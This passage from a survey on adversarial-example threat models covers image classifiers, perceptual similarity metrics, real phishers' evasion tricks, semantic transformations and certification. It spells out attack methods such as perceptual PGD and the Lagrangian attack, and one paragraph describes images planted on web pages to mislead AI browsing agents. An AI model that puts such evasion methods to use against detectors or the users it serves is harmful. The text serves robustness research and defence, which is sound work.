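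The researchers chose a perturbation budget of 0.05 after surveying artists, the people whose work it would alter. Each of the 1,156 artists saw three pairs of original and altered pictures and said whether they would post the altered one on their own website. More than 92% were willing at a budget of 0.05, and 32.8% were still willing at 0.2, where the alteration is plainly visible. The larger budget gave slightly better protection. Artists judged it successful in 96.1% of cases at 0.2 and 93.3% at 0.05, compared with 4.6% for unprotected work.

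The artist owns the original, can compare the two versions side by side and cares about the difference, so this case comes closer to requiring indistinguishability than any that Gilmer and colleagues considered. Even so, a third of the artists would accept visible damage. Some said that losing their style would be worse, and more than 80% said they already posted their work with watermarks or at reduced resolution. The survey measured how much damage artists are willing to accept, which depends on how much they fear being copied. A constraint for this case would have to be perceptual, but with a budget that each user could set.

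The same setting can also be more or less visible depending on the picture. A photographer writing for Fstoppers ran Glaze on a minimalist image and saw marks in its empty areas, even at low strength, but none in the busier parts. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* page warns that marks may be more visible when an artist combines Glaze with Nightshade, a companion program that teaches generators false associations.

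The two programs have been downloaded nearly nine million times in total, according to *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, an article on a French technology site. However, they don't offer lasting protection. A method called LightShed can detect the alterations and remove them, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. The Glaze team at the University of Chicago has answered such doubts by comparing its work to antivirus software, which is useful even though attackers eventually get round each version. LightShed also shows that software can detect changes hidden from people. For an artist whose opponent is a company processing millions of files, hiding changes from software may matter more than hiding them from people.

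Developers have also applied the idea to sound. TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats* describes AntiFake, a program that adds noise to voice recordings to stop AI from cloning the speaker's voice. Its developers intend the noise to be inaudible, for much the same reason that artists want their pictures to look right.

Some people who want to keep AI away from their work don't need to be subtle. Popular Science's *This font uses an optical illusion to hide from AI* describes Ghost Font, which writes a message in dots that drift upwards among other dots drifting down. People can read the words while the video plays, but no single frame shows them, and two 2026 models that the designer tried, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed to find them. The result is obviously not ordinary text, but the readers are cooperating, like the boxing audience, so it only has to be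 legible to them.

A newer candidate is an image that an attacker places on a web page to mislead an AI agent browsing for a user. The closest precedent is again ad blocking, because an ad blocker also looks at pages for a user. Tramèr and colleagues showed that one person's altered picture on a social network could make a blocker hide another person's post. The attacker in that case can start from any picture, and other visitors to the page have no original to compare it with. The picture therefore has to be non-suspicious, but it doesn't have to be indistinguishable from an original. If an agent works unattended on a page that few people visit, the picture may not even have to be non-suspicious. Stricter limits would apply where the image has to match a known one, such as a company's logo, or where the site's owner checks uploads against the originals.

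### What attackers have been seen to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do, which reasoning about scenarios cannot show. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Apruzzese (2023) wrote in slides on the work that the team found no evidence of any real incident caused by adversarial examples.

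The researchers then examined the records of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The system compares screenshots using several image classifiers, so it is the kind of target that researchers studying image perturbations have in mind. In July 2022, it flagged 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples. The others they reviewed were unlike anything in the system's training data.

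Even the 100 pages looked homemade. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of them, blurred the logo on 23, cropped something on 20 and stretched the logo on 11. Sixteen pages left out the company's name and 13 had no logo. Others contained misspellings of words that a detector might look for, such as "Passwrd". Phishers have used some of these tricks against text-reading software for decades.

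This is good evidence about common attacks but weaker evidence about rare ones. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that a picture alone cannot prove how it was made. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss any adversarial example effective enough to make the detector confident that the page was harmless.

The paper's title refers to how attackers search, not to which changes they can make. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) concedes that a real attacker might not use gradients, and supposes that such an attacker would make the same kinds of changes but pick them at random and keep the best. The set of allowed inputs is then the same, and only the search is slower. The phishers' changes to their pages are more relevant to the choice of constraint. Blurring, cropping and stretching a logo are large changes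 in any pixel norm, and leaving it out is larger still. Phishers can make such large changes because the page only has to convince a hurried person who isn't looking at the real site.

In a contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without altering how the pages looked in a browser. They could rewrite the underlying code however they liked. Four teams beat every detector on every page without changing the displayed pixels. A limit on visible change doesn't restrain an attacker when the detector relies on something people don't see.

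The same contest suggests that query counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The winning team, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries but sent its last entry on day 42. The third-place entrant, who worked alone, used 608 queries and finished by day 12. The fourth-place team made 9,982 queries, probably with a script. The dates overstate the difference in effort, since the winners waited to see what their rivals would do.

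Large companies also protect their models with other defences. At Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer has to get past checks for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour before any classifier is applied to the content of a post. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which check blocked them. An attack that needs thousands of queries to the content classifier would probably trip the check for automated activity.

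Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale pattern, not computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why anyone would prioritise this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already get through. The paper also summarises a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most of which did not know how to answer questions about adversarial machine learning and worried mainly about tampering with training data.

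In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could reach in their systems. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. The team concluded that academic threat models are often too generous to the attacker, for instance in how many queries they allow. All six kinds of attack the researchers studied, including adversarial examples, were possible against some of the systems people described, though the survey doesn't show that anyone has tried them.

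More recent work has not overturned this picture, but it adds little new evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies software that detects intruders on a computer network, cites earlier work for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. Lists of "real-world" attacks also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, and warns that academics carried out some such attacks with no malicious purpose and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

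All of this evidence comes from a period in which crude methods worked. Phishers who can evade detection by blurring a logo have no reason to learn gradient-based attacks, though they might if detectors began catching blurred logos. The absence of sophisticated attacks today is a reason to deal with the crude ones first, but it is weak evidence of what attackers would do against a much better defence.

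### Research problems and real threats

Catherine Olsson, who posts as catherio (2019), thought in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* that adversarial examples deserved serious study but that people usually gave the wrong reasons for it. An unsolved research problem can be important even if it doesn't describe a likely attack. On this view, small perturbations are a proof of concept. They are easy to find, which shows that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake, whether or not anyone would bother to alter a stop sign. A search for mistakes also doesn't require a hostile person. A company that tests thousands of images and keeps whichever gets the most clicks could select for a model's errors without meaning to.

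In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini similarly argues that a well-known picture of a cat that a model labels as guacamole exposes something fundamental about how machine learning models fail, even though nobody will use this mistake to attack anyone. Carlini (2021) also urged researchers to attack systems with realistic threat models, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers.

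Gilmer and colleagues largely accepted the distinction. They suggested that researchers could present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning and drop the claim to security. In a footnote, Goodfellow defended this work as basic research that might help security later.

A small norm ball is usually enough to show that a model is unreliable, but to show that a system is secure, a researcher has to start from the attacker's task and the people who will see the result. In the cases with the best evidence, this means allowing visible changes that preserve the content, such as cropping a boxing match, blurring a logo, or altering a picture in a way its owner is still willing to post. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no formula for determining whether a change preserves content. The best measures of image similarity they could cite were themselves neural networks, the kind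 of model whose robustness was in question.

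## Can a computed measure of visual similarity set the constraint?

A perceptual metric is a program that scores how different two images look. If the score were reliable, it could replace the pixel norm, and the attacker could use any image whose difference from the original scores below a set limit. Glaze already works this way. But the score has to match human judgments of the images that an attack finds, and an attack searches through images that nobody used to check the metric.

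### SSIM compares small patches

SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from 2004. It compares patches at the same position in two images and averages the results. For two patches x and y, Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual formula as a product of two factors:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2cov + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

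The first factor compares the average brightness of the patches, μₓ and μᵧ. The second compares their contrast, which is how much the pixel values vary (the standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ), and their structure, which is whether the values rise and fall in the same places (the covariance, cov). The constants C₁ and C₂, which are 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical patches score 1.

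Suppose a grey patch has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Raising a random half of the pixels by 0.1 and lowering the rest by 0.1 gives about 0.68. The two changes have the same size in every Lp norm, but the first only makes the patch a little lighter, while the second covers it in static. On a heavily textured patch, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same static gives 0.95. This fits the Fstoppers photographer's observation that Glaze's marks showed in empty areas and not in busy ones.

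Hameed and György show two altered versions of a handwritten 3 that are almost equally far from the original in L1, L2 and L-infinity. One is nearly unrecognisable and has an SSIM of 0.39. The other, which they made with an attack that limits SSIM, still looks like a 3 and has an SSIM of 0.58. They also adversarially trained an MNIST model at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and then attacked it. Projected gradient descent within that budget succeeded on 7% of the test images, while the SSIM attack succeeded on almost all.

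SSIM does no better than the norms on the finely striped image, though. Shifting the stripes by one pixel makes the covariance as negative as it can be, which gives an SSIM of about −0.996, close to the lowest possible score. Because SSIM compares pixels at matching positions, even a small shift or rotation can lower the score sharply.

### LPIPS and DreamSim compare what a network computes

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), from 2018, relies on a neural network that was built for another job. The network is usually an image classifier such as AlexNet. Each of its layers turns the picture into a grid, and at each position in the grid it produces a list of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly various learned patterns are present there. LPIPS runs both images through the network and compares their activations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*,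 write the distance as

D(x, x′) = sum over layers l of [ 1/(Hₗ × Wₗ) × sum over positions of ‖ωₗ ⊙ (aₗ − a′ₗ)‖² ]

Here aₗ and a′ₗ are the lists of activations for the two images at one position in layer l, each normalised so that overall strength does not matter. The weights ωₗ make some patterns count more than others, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The formula squares the weighted differences, adds them up, averages over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions in the layer, and sums over layers, so identical images score 0.

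The weights come from human judgements in a dataset called BAPPS. In each trial, people saw a reference image and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference. These choices rank one change against another, but they don't establish the score at which a person starts to notice a change, which a budget has to specify.

DreamSim, from 2023, compares summaries of whole images produced by several large vision models. It is also tuned to human judgments of similarity. Compared with LPIPS, it is more sensitive to layout and content and less sensitive to fine texture.

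### What an LPIPS budget allows

LPIPS scores have no natural unit, so an LPIPS budget is hard to interpret until someone measures familiar changes on the same scale. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, where they compared attacked images with two harmless changes. Their attack targets models that answer questions about pictures. It distorts a model's confidence without altering its answer, using perturbations within an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

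| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG copy | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack within 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

An LPIPS budget of 0.07 would allow the average attacked image but forbid the average cropped one, and a budget of 0.08 would allow both. No budget would allow the typical crop and forbid the typical attack, even though a two-pixel crop is a routine effect of resizing a photograph for a website. The crop scores even worse on SSIM. A limit loose enough to allow it would also allow nearly every attacked image in the study, since the lowest SSIM among them was 0.666.

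Individual images vary widely around these averages. With the same pixel budget, the highest LPIPS for a single attacked image was 0.385, nearly six times the mean. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the perturbation as small but noticeable on close inspection in a minority of images, and do not claim it is invisible.

### The neural perceptual threat model

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) describes the most developed attempt to use such a metric as a constraint. It starts from an ideal measure, d*(x, x′), of how different two images look to people, and a threshold, ε*, below which people cannot tell them apart. The perceptual threat model allows every x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. This set includes faint noise, slight warping and subtle recolouring, but excludes a bright sticker, which people can see even though it doesn't change what the picture shows.

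Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replaced it with a version of LPIPS and called the result the neural perceptual threat model. If φ(x) is the list of all the normalised activations for image x, an attack succeeds when the classifier gets x′ wrong and

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε.

This version leaves out the learned weights and takes a square root that the standard formula doesn't have, so their usual budget of 0.5 is on a different scale from the scores in the table above. They also noted that the true threshold ε* may vary from image to image, but their constraint uses the same ε for every image.

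#### Two ways to search the set

When a neural network computes the distance, clipping pixel values doesn't return an image to the allowed set, so Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that enforce the limit in other ways.

Perceptual projected gradient descent adapts the standard method of the same name. The difficulty is in choosing each step. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let J be the matrix that describes how much each activation changes when each pixel changes. For a small step of perceptual size η, the best direction is approximately

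δ = η × (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖(J⁺)ᵀg‖,

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, a substitute for an inverse that J may not have. The denominator only sets the length of the step. The important part is (JᵀJ)⁻¹, which stretches the step in directions where changing the pixels barely changes the activations. The attack therefore makes its largest changes where the metric is least sensitive. That is harmless if people are insensitive to the same changes, and a serious problem if they aren't. Computing the formula exactly would be too expensive, so the attack approximates both the step and the return to the set.

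The Lagrangian perceptual attack lets the image leave the set and charges a penalty for it. It maximises

L(f(x′), y) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where L is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it. The attack starts with a λ of 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result ends up outside the set, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside after that, the attack pulls it back in.

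Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of the Lagrangian attack, which tries only one schedule for λ and skips the final correction. Some training images therefore fall slightly outside the budget, which matters less in training than in a test. The distance can come from a fixed AlexNet or from the classifier being trained. In the second case, the definition of "similar" changes as the classifier learns.

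#### The human study

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their metric with about 14,000 judgements from online workers. Each worker saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another picture for one second, then said whether the two pictures were the same. The pairs covered seven kinds of attack, each at three budgets. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is roughly the false-alarm rate.

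The share of pairs that people called different rose with the average LPIPS distance, with a correlation of 0.94 when AlexNet supplied the activations. Even an AlexNet with random weights did better than L2. This is good evidence that LPIPS can put different kinds of attack on one rough scale, but weaker evidence about individual images. The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, while a constraint has to accept or reject one image at a time.

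In results from Laidlaw and colleagues' appendix, at an LPIPS budget of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes from the projected attack and 27% of those from the Lagrangian attack. The Lagrangian attack is much stronger. It fooled a model trained against it 98.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the projected attack. If LPIPS matched human perception, searching harder within the same budget should not make the changes so much easier to see. Part of the gap may come from the weaker attack not using its whole budget, but the stronger attack may also be better at finding changes that people notice and LPIPS underrates.

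In the same study, people noticed 11% of ordinary L-infinity perturbations at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255, even with only a second to look at each picture.

#### How well the training worked

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their classifiers on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, against five attacks that perceptual training had not used: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, changes to an image's JPEG-compressed form, warping and recolouring. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly. "All five" counts an image only if all five attacks failed on it.

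| Training | Unaltered | Warping | Recolouring | JPEG | L2 | L-infinity | All five | Lagrangian perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, own activations | 72.6 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
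| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 41.0 | 46.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

This result was impressive at the time, because a model trained against L-infinity noise had almost no protection against warping, while a perceptually trained model had some protection against every attack tested. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that LPIPS assigns similar distances to different attacks that are about equally visible, whereas the Lp distances of those attacks vary enormously. An Lp budget large enough to cover all of them would be too large to train with.

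The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst of several attacks at once gave 21.4% accuracy against all of them together and 84.0% on unaltered images. Perceptual training with the model's own activations gave 21.9% and 82.4%, and took a quarter of the training time. The AlexNet version reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 71.6%.

The last column of the ImageNet-100 table shows that models trained against perceptual attacks kept at most 2.4% accuracy under the full Lagrangian attack. In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) later attacked a perceptually trained model at its training budget of 0.5, using a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation. Their method succeeded on 100% of images, compared with 97.0% for the Lagrangian attack and 38.5% for the projected attack. Judged by the projected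 attack alone, the model would have seemed fairly robust.

Robustness to ordinary noise held up much better. Liang and colleagues combined their method with a strong standard attack and lowered the AlexNet version's accuracy to 40.9% under L2 and 45.2% under L-infinity, close to the 41.0% and 46.8% that Laidlaw and colleagues had reported. Perceptual training is therefore better seen as moderate protection against several kinds of change than as a complete defence within its own constraint.

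A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the model is at fault. Some of the allowed images might no longer show the original class, as happened with the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether they noticed a change, not what the altered images showed, so we can't tell from their study whether the images still showed the original class.

### Fooling the metric

LPIPS and DreamSim are neural networks, so adversarial examples can fool them too. Using one network to decide which inputs are fair tests of another looks circular.

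In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 trials from BAPPS in which all the human judges had chosen the same distorted image as closer to the reference, and perturbed that image to make a metric rank the other one closer. Every metric they tried was vulnerable, including SSIM. One successful attack changes a single pixel and needs only the metric's scores, not its internals. Some perturbations that warped the image to reverse LPIPS's ranking also reversed the rankings of other metrics.

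DreamSim is no more robust. *LipSim* (2023) reports that an L2 perturbation of size 0.5 halves the rate at which DreamSim agrees with people, and one of size 2.0 reduces it to zero. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image changes each colour value by about a third of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

In these experiments, the metric overestimated the difference between two images that look alike. A constraint with this fault wrongly forbids some harmless changes, so a model can pass the test and still be vulnerable to them. This fault doesn't allow images that look wrong, though. It is more serious when the metric is used to recognise copies. As Ghildyal and Liu point out, someone could add an invisible perturbation to a copyrighted picture so that software no longer matches it to the original.

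Underestimating a difference is the worse error for a constraint, because the attacker can then make visible changes that count as small. There is less evidence of this error, but it points the same way. Besides the gap between Laidlaw and colleagues' two attacks, it includes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues ran the same attack with different measures of distance. With SSIM, the attack put a lot of noise along the edges of the picture. SSIM's patches probably overlap less there, so the edges count for less in the average. With LPIPS, the changes looked more like shifts in lighting and were harder to spot. However, Wang and colleagues judged this from sample pictures and did not ask viewers.

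### Metrics built to resist attack

One reply to the objection is to make the metric robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) keeps the LPIPS method but takes the activations from an adversarially trained network. Changing the metric also changes which images the constraint allows, so a model that resists attacks bounded by LPIPS may not resist those bounded by R-LPIPS.

LipSim uses a network that provably limits how much its output can change when the input changes, so a small L2 perturbation can have only a small effect on the similarity score. This rules out the kind of failure seen in DreamSim.

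The guarantee has two limitations as a basis for a constraint. It is stated in L2, one of the norms that perceptual metrics were supposed to replace. It also covers only one direction of error, because a proof of stability can't show that visibly different images get large distances. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would be perfectly stable but useless as a constraint, since it would allow the attacker to make any change. Whether a metric gives large distances to visibly different images still has to be checked against human judgments.

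*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports more encouraging results. CLIP is a family of models that learn from pictures paired with captions. After adversarial training, CLIP models gave a metric that resisted attack and beat existing metrics without tuning on human judgements. With tuning, it matched the best metrics and remained robust. In a test on filtering explicit images, a small perturbation made ordinary metrics useless, while the robust metric kept its accuracy.

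If robust networks respond to images more as people do, resistance to attack and agreement with people may be compatible goals. The approach is still circular, because adversarial training needs its own constraint, but that constraint could be so tight that nobody disputes it. A metric trained on changes too small to see might then measure larger changes sensibly. The 2025 result makes this plausible, but showing it would require people to look at images that an attacker made specifically to exploit the robust metric.

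### When old attacks get better perceptual scores

Researchers also use perceptual metrics to compare attacks, but a recent result casts doubt on that use. Several modern attacks are designed to produce natural-looking images. DiffAttack, DiffPGD and AdvAD, for example, do this with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. In *DASH*, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) asked whether older attacks based on pixel norms could do as well if combined properly.

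DASH runs ten existing attacks on an image and takes a weighted average of the results. It then feeds that average into another round, usually for three rounds in all. It learns the weights by minimising

1.3 × (the model's confidence in the correct class) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM).

The table shows the results against one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model. The success rate is an average over five conditions, one with the model alone and four with added filters meant to clean up the image. CW is a 2017 attack that searches for a small L2 change.

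| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.014 |
| CW, carefully tuned | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.015 |
| DiffAttack | 77.2% | 0.912 | 0.017 |
| DiffPGD | 75.8% | 0.912 | 0.017 |
| AdvAD | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.029 |

DASH succeeded more often than the purpose-built attacks, and its images were closer to the originals. SSIM is part of what DASH optimises, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising, but it also led on LPIPS, which it does not optimise. CW, which uses no perceptual score, also beat the three diffusion attacks on both measures here. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where CW had a mean LPIPS of 0.026, compared with 0.076 for DiffAttack and 0.195 for AdvAD.

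One explanation is that the purpose-built attacks are not very good, and that a little carefully placed noise is harder to see than any change a diffusion model makes. Another is that the scores are biased towards noise. SSIM and LPIPS both compare images position by position, so an attack that slightly redraws a texture or moves an edge scores badly, even if the result looks like an untouched photograph. Viewers who never see the original might prefer the redrawn picture to the noisy one.

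We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because Nafi and colleagues measured visibility only with computed scores. The right measure also depends on who is looking. For an artist who compares the two versions, it is closeness to the original, but an advertisement only has to look normal, so choosing the attack with the higher SSIM may be a mistake.

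## Can the constraint be built from realistic changes such as rotation, colour or weather?

Instead of measuring how far an altered image is from the original, a researcher can list the changes that an attacker may make. The altered image is then

x′ = T(x, θ),

where T is a named transformation, such as rotation, and θ is a short list of bounded settings, such as an angle. Researchers call these transformations semantic because they change a picture in ways that people can name. Shifting the striped image by one pixel, which scored as a huge change in both L2 and SSIM, is just a very small value of θ.

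Building the constraint from realistic changes requires choosing a list of allowed changes instead of a distance. As with any constraint, the list should include the changes an attacker would use (coverage), and every image it allows should keep its original label (validity).

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested classifiers against an attacker who can only rotate and shift an image. The attacker may turn it by up to 30 degrees either way and move it by about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. If we measure positions from the centre, the pixel at (u, v) moves to

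(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv),

where θ is now just the angle, and δu and δv are the shifts. With an angle of 30 degrees and a shift of 3 pixels along u, the pixel at (10, 0) moves to (11.66, 5). No pixel sits at 11.66, so the program blends neighbouring values. It fills the empty corners with black.

An attacker can search by brute force because only the horizontal shift, vertical shift and angle vary. Engstrom and colleagues tried five shifts along each axis (−3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels on CIFAR-10) and 31 angles two degrees apart, for a total of 775 versions of each image (5 × 5 × 31). An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 to the power of 3,072 versions. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network still classified correctly after each kind of search.

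| Training | Unaltered | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random tries | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 80.2 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |

These networks date from 2017, so their scores are out of date, but the differences between the search methods still matter. Gradient search is the standard tool for pixel norms, and an evaluator who relied on it here would have overstated the ordinary network's robust accuracy by about 60 percentage points. Ten random guesses did better than 200 gradient steps because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on a low peak.

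L-infinity training gave almost no protection, and on MNIST accuracy under the grid search fell from 26.0% for the ordinary network to 1.2% for the adversarially trained one. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image worked better, reaching 69.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full grid search. Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 82% by also taking a vote among the network's predictions for several random versions of each test image.

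This set has good validity, because a photograph of a dog tilted by 30 degrees still shows a dog. The angle has to be limited, though, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Cropping could also have made some images unfairly hard to classify, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still scored only 6.6% in a repeat test with a border wide enough to keep the whole image in view.

The set has poor coverage, excluding most of what the phishers did to logos, such as blurring, stretching and cropping. Small details of the software also matter. Networks trained on images with black corners lost a lot of accuracy when the corners contained a mirror image of the picture instead, and vice versa.

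### Bending, recolouring and combining

Researchers have defined many other sets of allowed changes by hand. Engstrom and colleagues describe one, usually called spatial flow, in which the attacker moves each pixel separately but must move neighbouring pixels in similar ways, so the picture bends like rubber. This set covers far more changes than rotation does, and it also needs a tighter limit, because enough bending closes the top of a 4 and turns it into a 9.

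A constraint based on colour might allow all the reds in a picture to shift together, which is harmless for most objects but not for a traffic light. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) cites an attack that recolours selectively, based on what the picture shows and how people perceive colour. A constraint built this way depends on how another program interprets the picture.

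The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another. It suits the striped image well because every white column moves by one pixel, making the average distance only one pixel. But the amount of brightness moved is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed, since an attacker can turn a 3 into an 8 by moving very little.

Real attackers can also combine changes. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) represents rotation, shifting, cropping and scaling as one transformation with six numbers and sets a single limit on their combined size. This is convenient for gradient search, but it still requires choosing a norm, though for six numbers instead of thousands. Someone has to decide how many degrees of rotation count the same as one pixel of shift.

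Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, measured the effect of combining changes. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 as percentages of images classified correctly. The attacked columns report the stronger of two attacks, and the certified column gives the percentage of images for which they could prove that no allowed setting causes an error.

| Allowed changes | Ordinary model, attacked | Smoothed model, attacked | Smoothed model, certified |
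|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | 21.4 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| The same, plus brightness up to 20% | 9.0 | 68.2 | 61.4 |
| The same, plus L2 noise up to 0.05 | 0.4 | 64.0 | 55.2 |

The added noise is only a tenth of the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, yet it removed nearly all the accuracy the ordinary model had left. Testing each change separately would have missed this. Combining changes can also make images invalid, because a picture that is still clear after blurring or darkening alone may be unreadable after both. To keep the combined images valid, a researcher may have to tighten every individual limit, which gives up some of the coverage the combination was supposed to add.

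### What certification can guarantee

The model in the last two columns is smoothed, so it classifies many randomly transformed copies of an image and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a large enough margin, Li and colleagues can prove that no setting of the transformation within a certain range changes the result. The guarantee has a 0.1% chance of error because it relies on random sampling.

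The proof is easiest when applying a transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. For example, brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. Rotation is not quite resolvable, because each rotation blends pixels, so two small turns blur the picture more than one large turn. Li and colleagues therefore check closely spaced angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 setting) and calculate a limit on how much the picture can change between neighbouring angles. A plain grid search has no such limit, so an angle between two grid points might still fool the model.

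On ImageNet, smoothed models were certified robust on 70.0% of images for brightness changes of up to 40%, 61.4% for combined brightness and contrast changes, and 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Under rotation attacks, the smoothed model had 37.8% accuracy and an ordinary model had 37.0%, so smoothing made it possible to prove robustness to rotation but raised accuracy under attack by only 0.8 percentage points.

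Later work widened the range of transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) observes that earlier smoothing methods handled only simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties, and aims to handle more complex ones. *General Lipschitz* (2023) gives a numerical procedure for certifying robustness to combinations of resolvable transformations.

Each certificate covers the transformation exactly as the software performs it. Li and colleagues' rotation blacks out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the image, which doesn't happen when someone tilts a camera. As with the pixel-norm proofs on MNIST, a certificate can't show that the answer should stay the same, because that depends on the range of settings the researcher chose.

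### Learning the set from pairs of images

There is no simple formula that turns a clear photograph into a foggy one. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning the set from examples instead. They start with pairs of images, each consisting of an original x and a changed version x̃, and train a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts:

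- The encoder looks at both images and summarises the change as a list of numbers, called a latent code.
- The decoder, g, receives the original and the code and tries to reproduce the changed image.
- The prior network sees only the original and predicts which codes are likely, giving an average μ(x) and a spread σ(x).

Training rewards accurate reproduction and penalises codes that differ too much from the prediction. The learned perturbation set is then

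S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = u × σ(x) + μ(x), ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The attacker chooses a code u, and the decoder turns it into an image. The limit on u is an ordinary L2 ball, so projected gradient descent, adversarial training and smoothing all work on codes instead of pixels with little modification.

Wong and Kolter require such a set to have two properties. The "necessary subset" property is that, for a real changed image x̃, the set contains some x′ within a small distance δ of x̃. The "sufficient likelihood" property is that real changes are reasonably likely when codes are drawn at random from the ball, which makes the set useful for generating ordinary training data. They prove that an autoencoder has both properties if it is trained well enough.

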